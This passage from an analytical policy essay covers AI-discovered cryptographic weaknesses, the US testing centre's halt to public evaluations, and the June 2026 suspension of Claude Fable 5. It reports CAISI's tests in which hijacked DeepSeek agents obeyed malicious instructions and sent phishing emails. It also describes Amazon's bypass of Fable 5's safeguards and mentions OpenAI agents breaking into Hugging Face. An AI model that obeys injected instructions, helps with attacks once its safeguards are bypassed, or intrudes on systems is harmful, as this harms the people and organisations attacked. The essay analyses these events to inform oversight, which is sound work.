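| Joint statement, December 5 | The US government | That weaknesses exist | It followed a partial warning and a market fall, and calmed the market only briefly |

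HAWK, a method for creating digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview used about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The attack cut the work of breaking a key of the smallest size by a factor of about 67 million, but larger keys remained impractical to attack.

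Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they helped verify it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The company gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, then published the whole attack with demonstration code. HAWK's designers withdrew it within days. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, called this good news because public review had caught a weak candidate before anybody relied on it. That seems right, and it was an easy case for publication because no system used HAWK, so the full details exposed no one.

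Anthropic said this at the time, and asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in encryption that people were using. Anthropic and OpenAI had to answer that question four months later.

The November 30 papers came first and covered lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published these in full as well. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical and did not affect today's encryption. Because the papers were public, companies could also assess whether the findings affected them. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had already told customers that the work did not break Bitcoin or affect the signatures it uses.

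Two days later, no outsider could give that sort of assurance. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries about cryptography in current use. The agency called the discoveries a significant threat. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Neither statement named an algorithm or gave the resources an attack would require.

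Bitcoin fell by almost 14% on December 3, to its lowest price since August 2024 (BNN Bloomberg, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). In Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), the head of research at the investment firm CoinShares attributes the fall "in significant part" to fears about cryptography. Investors were also nervous about rising interest rates. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

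On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tried to reassure the public in the joint statement. They confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain the same afternoon.

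The evidence does not show that the vagueness caused the market to fall. The December findings concern encryption that people use today, and a full account of them might have caused a bigger fall. The contradictory messages were also harmful. Caputo and colleagues describe even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how severe the threat was. The agencies could have reduced that confusion by issuing one agreed statement, without adding technical detail.

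### Whether a bare announcement already helps attackers

Some would say that even the joint statement revealed too much, because knowing that a problem has a solution makes it much easier to solve. Anthropic's July work supports this view. When a researcher first asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the model declined to try because it considered progress impossible. After the researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas, it found an improvement within days. Human attackers probably behave similarly, and may hesitate to spend $100,000 on a search that might find nothing. Since December they have known that there is something to find and that an AI model can find it. They also know from the statement that they can skip the newer standards.

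The reply is that others would probably have found the weaknesses anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI both found them while working separately, and they point out in their statement that labs outside America are doing research too. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The repair also depends on many banks, hospitals and government offices changing their encryption, and they are unlikely to hurry without being told why. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own change forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

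The reply seems stronger for encryption, because a repair that takes years and involves nearly everyone cannot happen in secret, and speeding it up by even a quarter would offset a fairly large rise in the number of people searching. The objection is stronger when one company can patch a flaw in two weeks without any public announcement.

The reply justifies announcing the danger, but not keeping the details secret with no end date. In April Anthropic published hashes of its secret findings and a deadline for revealing them. The December statement contains neither, so even after the world has changed its encryption, outsiders may have no way to check what the two companies knew or when.

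## The US testing centre: public reports on Chinese models, then none

The US government's testing centre had stopped publishing its evaluations by the time Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026. In 2024 it had published results for two American models within weeks of their release. It then published reports on Chinese models that anyone could already download. In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing.

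### The reports on DeepSeek

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. On September 30, 2025, the centre released one on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were private benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

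The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

The most serious findings were about safeguards. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to obey than those running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading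 Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Many companies could use this information, since downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But "twelve times" means little to a buyer who doesn't know how often the American agents obeyed, and CAISI's announcement left that out. The 8% figure covers one common jailbreak, so it doesn't show that American safeguards would stop a determined attacker. In 2024 the American and British institutes had routinely got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards.

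CAISI could publish adverse findings about DeepSeek's models about as easily as a tester ever can. It needed nothing from DeepSeek, because it could download the models and run them on rented chips. It therefore had no confidentiality agreement to honour, no early access to lose and no unreleased product to protect. Attackers gained very little from the 94% figure because they could try the same jailbreak on their own copies.

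The report also served a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The results may still be sound, but readers have good reason to check them because the official presenting them was also promoting the competing products.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

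The centre's next DeepSeek report was easier to check. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on May 1, 2026, gives scores on nine benchmarks in five subjects.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
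| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | Three competitions | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

CAISI concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested but about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

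CAISI reached its figure using item response theory, a method from school testing, with the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI used software to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take about 28 points. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

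Critics could accuse a US government body of picking tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI said that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them by their results. It also used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public benchmark to check that it was running the model properly.

This answers the charge that CAISI picked its tests after seeing the scores, but the estimate still depends heavily on three benchmarks. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine, was close behind on two, and fell well behind only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI weighted the subjects equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 made up two fifths of the total. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tasks are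 not public, so outsiders cannot fully repeat those tests.

CAISI had a good reason to use private tasks, since a model cannot have memorised the answers. V4's weaker results on them may mean that public benchmarks overstate its ability, or that the private tasks happen to suit American models. Readers can see how much the result depends on the private tasks from the published table, but not from the single figure of eight months.

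The report also found, awkwardly for Lutnick's message, that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Seven months earlier, the centre had found DeepSeek more expensive. Publishing the change is some evidence that the centre's staff were reporting what they found. However, the V4 report did not cover safeguards, so buyers could not learn from it whether DeepSeek had improved on the 94%.

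### How many evaluations became public

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on May 5, 2026, reports that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations. NIST's June list of the centre's publications includes four evaluation reports: two from 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and two on DeepSeek. If all four are counted in that total, the centre had published at most about a tenth of its evaluations.

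The true share may be lower. NIST gave the figure while describing evaluations under agreements with developers. If the figure covers only those evaluations, it excludes DeepSeek, and only the two reports from 2024 count, or about one in twenty. Neither fraction is exact, because NIST did not say what counts as an evaluation and one report can cover several models.

The list has no reports on unreleased American models after the o1 report of December 2024. With the halt in June 2026, the public therefore mainly lost the evaluations of Chinese models, which also gave the scores of released American models for comparison, and the chance that the centre would report on unreleased American models again.

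### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The halt came a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two schemes for new AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the work.

The first is a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not give the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will count, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

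The second scheme is a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", under terms that include confidentiality, nondisclosure and protection of intellectual property. It can also help the government choose those partners, which would get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

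The NSA director has a central role, but its extent is unclear. Under one sentence, officials are to develop the benchmarks, "determine the threshold" and share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under the next, the NSA director makes "such a determination". In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) takes this to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. Ropes & Gray takes it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The firm's reading fits the text better, because the first sentence uses "determine" only for the threshold. The difference may not matter much in practice, since an intelligence agency that runs a classified test will strongly influence who sees the results.

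The order does not mention CAISI. It involves NIST's director only through the Commerce Secretary, whom the lead agencies must consult. It contains no instruction to stop publishing, and it allows for sharing assessments with researchers. Its classified benchmarks cover only hacking, so it does not require secrecy about tests of biology, mathematics or resistance to jailbreaks.

### The halt to public reports

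On June 9, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the account. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to go on testing models and working with other agencies.

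Officials disagreed about the change, and some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, had called for a stronger centre the week before. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26. He accepted the security concerns, including the risk that foreign states might steal or tamper with American technology, and praised the NSA's expertise. But he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed to the DeepSeek reports, which had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and argued that open findings also help other researchers. Budd supported the administration's aims and asked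 only for what it could safely release, so his request is hard to dismiss as partisan or naive about security.

Work on the framework was supposed to justify the pause. Officials finished it by its August deadline, but the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, found in November that the centre was still not publishing. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had also lost staff and had no permanent leader. One director served for only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST in charge. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

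Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre could run more tests whose results nobody outside the government sees. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

### A framework that only its participants can read

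The administration has kept the testing rules private as well as the results. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it, saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), staff went over it the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

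Companies outside the meeting could not find out what the government expected of them. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that policymakers, researchers and allied governments did not know either. It was also unclear whether the framework covered open-weight models, for which an adverse finding before release matters most. Axios's sources said the meeting had discussed open-source models, but Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as a review of models whose code is not public.

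Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the rules from four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued the agencies on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asks for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It does not ask for the classified benchmarks, the threshold or any model's test results, so even a complete victory would leave the test results secret.

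The government soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything of interest was blacked out, apart from the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later in September. On November 2, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the National Cyber Director's office had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

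In October, two Democratic senators also asked how far the industry had influenced the rules, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The companies that will be tested have seen the framework, but members of Congress could not check whether those companies had helped to weaken it.

Withholding the rules is harder to justify than withholding the results. A description of who tests a model, how long testing takes and how appeals work would not help anyone attack a hospital. It might reveal some of what the government looks for, but Protect Democracy's request already excluded the benchmarks. Officials may have other legal grounds for withholding the documents, such as protecting internal discussions or companies' commercial information. Those grounds would apply more strongly to drafts and particular deals than to the final text of a national policy.

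### Testing before the British

The US government has also reportedly asked developers to let its agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The order's wording is consistent with this, since it gives the government its 30 days before any "other trusted partners". In August, Axios could not establish whether those partners could include a foreign government. In a September article, Kelly relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic at all.

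Going second could leave UK AISI short of time even if it kept its access. If a developer finished a model 40 days before its planned release and American agencies took the full 30 days, UK AISI would have 10 days left unless the developer postponed the release. By UK AISI's own estimates, 10 days might be enough for a round of automated tests but not for the deepest studies.

The request has reasonable grounds. American agencies may want to know about a dangerous ability before the developer sends the model abroad, even to a close ally, because each extra copy or connection gives thieves another chance to steal it. But UK AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview, while the American centre published nothing about any model after May. If UK AISI has less time with each model, the public loses evidence, even though no American official has redacted anything.

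### The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy can point to NIST's statement in May that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Tests of these versions show what a foreign spy service could do if it stole the model, which is more dangerous to reveal than how well the public version behaves. An evaluator working with the NSA might also test whether a model can rediscover a software flaw that the agency uses for spying. The agency could not publish that task, and even a score might reveal that such a flaw exists.

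Scores that are harmless individually can be useful to an enemy together. If the centre published each American model's hacking score before release, a foreign intelligence service could see which company had just taken the lead and concentrate on stealing its model. Developers could also easily game a published threshold by training their models to score just below it.

Testing depends on developers' cooperation because the order gives the government no power to demand a model. Developers can refuse if they expect a damaging report or a leak of their trade secrets, and Ropes & Gray advises them to examine the confidentiality terms carefully before they join. If the only alternative to a secret test is no test, the secret test is better, since officials can at least ask the developer to fix any problems they find.

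The government can also warn defenders, such as banks, about software flaws without issuing a public report. In July it launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws and helps coordinate repairs. Trusted partners are supposed to get early access to the strongest models for the same purpose.

There was a good case for pausing publication in June. The NSA was still deciding what its benchmarks would cover, and an unclassified report might have revealed a task or method that the agency was about to classify. That disclosure would have been irreversible, while two months without reports would have been a small loss.

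### What the public, buyers and defenders lose

The case for secrecy supports withholding hazardous tasks, some detailed scores and the classified threshold, but it is much weaker for the complete and open-ended halt that followed. It does not explain why CAISI cannot publish a jailbreak rate for a Chinese model that any foreign spy can download, or a mathematics score for a product already on sale. An official ranking might direct criminals to the best free model for hacking, but developers' own reports and public leaderboards already provide much of that guidance, while buyers have few sources as well equipped as a government laboratory.

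First, outside researchers can no longer check the results. When CAISI published its V4 scores, readers could see that the eight-month gap depended mainly on three benchmarks. If an official now tells Congress in a private briefing that a model is eight months behind, or dangerously far ahead, researchers cannot examine the reasoning. Evaluators outside government also cannot tell which risks the official tests cover, so they might repeat the government's work or leave the same gaps. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, for example, independent researchers could not find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of behaviour.

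Protect Democracy contrasts this with what OpenAI and outside evaluators did after the break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. The comparison is not quite fair to the government, since they were describing an attack that was over, while a pre-release test may describe one that has yet to happen. Still, they published detailed accounts of dangerous behaviour by advanced models, which suggests that such findings don't always have to be withheld.

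Secret results are also easier to influence politically. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the administration, notes in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that some AI developers made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for regulatory exemptions. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser, also reportedly delayed the order until officials had cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Political pressure can also hurt a company. In February the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, which a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of power.

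None of this proves that anyone has altered a test result, but secrecy would make it easy for officials to hide a friendly company's failure or exaggerate a rival's. An honest official would have no easy way to prove that this had not happened. The Commerce Department's June suspension of two Anthropic models prompted suspicions of this kind, which allies of the administration denied.

Publication is only a partial protection, because officials can still choose what to publish. Between early 2025 and May 2026, the centre's public evaluations focused on Chinese models, while its tests of unreleased American models stayed private. Even if every DeepSeek report were accurate, readers would still get a one-sided view. A rule that set in advance which evaluations become public would address this better than a promise to publish more.

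Buyers and defenders who are not trusted partners have lost the most practical information. A software company choosing between DeepSeek and an American model can no longer get new jailbreak or hijacking rates from CAISI. Protect Democracy points out that a company's customers cannot tell whether their supplier has privileged access to the strongest models, and that independent open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. Those developers maintain software that banks and hospitals use. GOLD EAGLE may eventually notify them of a particular flaw, but a hospital cannot learn from a list of flaws whether the AI agent it is about to install obeys malicious instructions.

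Secrecy can create security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems may attract attackers. The agencies involved are also understaffed. According to the Brennan Center, CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader as of June. A small or depleted team is more likely to misread a result, and outsiders could catch some of its mistakes if they could see the scores.

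The argument about cooperation is harder to answer, because developers might well refuse tests if every bad result became public. But it applies only to evaluations that need the developer's consent, and those in the DeepSeek reports did not. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept cooperating after they accepted public reports on their American models in 2024, which included scores and, in Anthropic's case, a plain statement that jailbreaks worked. Today's findings may be more damaging, and developers may be less willing, but the administration has not shown that any company asked for complete silence as a condition of taking part.

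## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In the week that the *Wall Street Journal* reported the halt at CAISI, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, issued an order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, off the market. The order was based on a finding by Amazon researchers, which the department did not publish. The researchers tested the model after its release, and no law required them to, but the case is relevant here because the government acted on their adverse finding before giving Anthropic a written account of it.

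### Who knew what, and when

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the government knew the release date and did not object.

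By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also called officials. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the test on its own initiative, because Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (cited in Fortune, 2026).

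Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned only a "national security threat". The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

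That night Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. In the same statement, it said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. These claims can both be true, because Anthropic knew about the bypass from Amazon but had to guess whether the government was relying on Amazon's report and whether officials had anything else.

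The government may well have had concerns beyond the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic maintains that officials did not raise Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If the reports are right, even a complete fix for the jailbreak would not have addressed one of the government's main concerns.

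Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. In a letter of June 26, he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, on the grounds that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it was unclear how the company had dealt with the concerns. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments in the second letter, which were that Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. These commitments all concern future conduct, and Sobhan's account of the letter mentions no test result.

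### What Amazon found

Amazon has kept its report private. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Almost everything publicly known about the report's contents therefore comes from Anthropic and a reader Anthropic chose.

That reader was Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Claude models some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused one kind of security request but complied with a related one, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to produce scripts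 for testing repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work that nobody could block without making the model worse at fixing software.

Anthropic's later description sounds a little more serious than its June 12 statement, which mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that the model had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code and Moussouris's test scripts could be the same thing, because one way to check a repair is to try the attack it should stop. A large part of the dispute is whether to call such a script a test or a weapon, and outsiders cannot read the script.

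Anthropic's main argument was that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. It reported that all eight models it tested, even Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of the single exploit. The only evidence for these results is Anthropic's own account, which gave no transcripts or numbers of attempts. Other people can use those models, but they can't repeat the test without Amazon's files.

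Even if the comparison is accurate, it shows only that Amazon's particular results were unremarkable, not whether the same method would have got more out of Fable 5 on harder targets. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's view that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denies that it exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Settling this would require trying the method on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic's account describes no such test, and the government has published nothing.

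Dozens of security practitioners sided with Anthropic in an open letter on June 15. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the reported results. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. Others may have read it by June 16, when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter interviewed for PBS by Sy and Hudgins said that many experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* also opposed the order, relying on Anthropic's public statement, but accepted Lutnick's concern that determined attackers can get round a model's safeguards. These people know what current models can do, so their scepticism deserves some weight,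 but their agreement is weaker evidence about this finding because much of it relies on information from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside test published in August, found that Fable 5 resisted every jailbreak the researchers tried. Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards by then, so the result is weak evidence about the version that Amazon tested.

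### The government's account

Officials explained the order mostly by describing Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused. Sacks said he believed this based on conversations with people inside and outside government. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also quotes an unnamed source who said that Anthropic initially declined to do anything. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused. Perhaps each side described the conversation honestly. Anthropic already knew of Amazon's bypass and thought it minor. Officials could easily have taken that response as a refusal, while Anthropic heard a demand to withdraw a product without reasons.

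In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls, gave the clearest statement on the record. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

CAISI's opinion of Fable 5 is therefore important, but the public knows it only through Anthropic. In one sentence of its June 30 post, the company wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

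Anthropic probably did not invent CAISI's conclusion, since it still needed the Commerce Department's goodwill and misquoting the department's own laboratory would have been reckless. But Anthropic's sentence is weak evidence. The company had just lost its best product for more than two weeks and had a strong incentive to pick CAISI's most flattering conclusion. It gave no scores, methods or dates, so readers can't tell how hard CAISI tried to break the safeguards or whether it had reservations. Strong safeguards can also have one serious hole, and the sentence leaves out what CAISI thought of Amazon's finding. Because its public reports were halted, CAISI was in a poor position to add context or correct a misleading summary.

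The sentence is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is odd that its parent department suspended the model based on a government evaluation. CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12, or its evaluation may have concerned the model's abilities rather than its safeguards. A one-page summary from CAISI would have cleared up the discrepancy.

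Claims passed on in this way also tend to become exaggerated. Anthropic said that its new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and mentioned CAISI's general opinion separately. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) then reported that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, although Anthropic had not claimed that it had.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

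Anthropic concluded that governments and developers needed a common way to grade such findings. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria and is modelled on the scores security teams give software flaws.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
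| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | It takes specialist work to find | It is already public |

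In the version that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, graders add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is several times more serious than the one below it. Graders may raise the result if the criteria miss something, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

That last rule would have decided the Fable 5 case. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and the finding is at or near the bottom of the scale. If the officials are right that the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities, the finding scores high on capability gain and breadth. The scale could not have settled the argument, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed mainly about the first row and needed a comparison they both trusted.

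A regulator could publish such a grade without describing the method. An attacker could not learn from "CJS-3" how to word a request. The separate scores reveal slightly more, since high marks for ease and discoverability suggest that a search would take little effort, so it would be sensible to withhold them until the developer has a fix. In June there was very little risk that a bad grade would attract attackers, because Fable 5 was offline and the order had already made it public that the government considered the bypass serious.

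The grade would need a date and a list of the models used for comparison. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A single number also leaves out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak matters far more in a system that can change a company's computers than in a customer-service chatbot.

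Deciding who should do the grading is harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but point out that developers like to boast of surviving outside attacks, which gives them a reason to grade findings too low. They want an outside body to assign the grades, embargo the findings while developers make repairs, and then publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would give the work to CAISI and the NSA, which would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and authorise what to disclose. That would have produced the missing comparison in June, although the halt to public reports might have prevented CAISI from publishing it.

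### Fast action and an unchecked finding

The government's best defence is that it may have had very little time. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. If the bypass gave users access to those skills, a public debate would have helped attackers most. The government got both models offline about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

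Officials had some reason to keep the details from the public on that first day, but they protected nothing by leaving the specifics out of their letter to Anthropic, which already knew Amazon's method and was best placed to block it. Commerce also did not need to omit the specifics to act quickly. It could move fast because it used a private notice to a single company, which, Kessler said, does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

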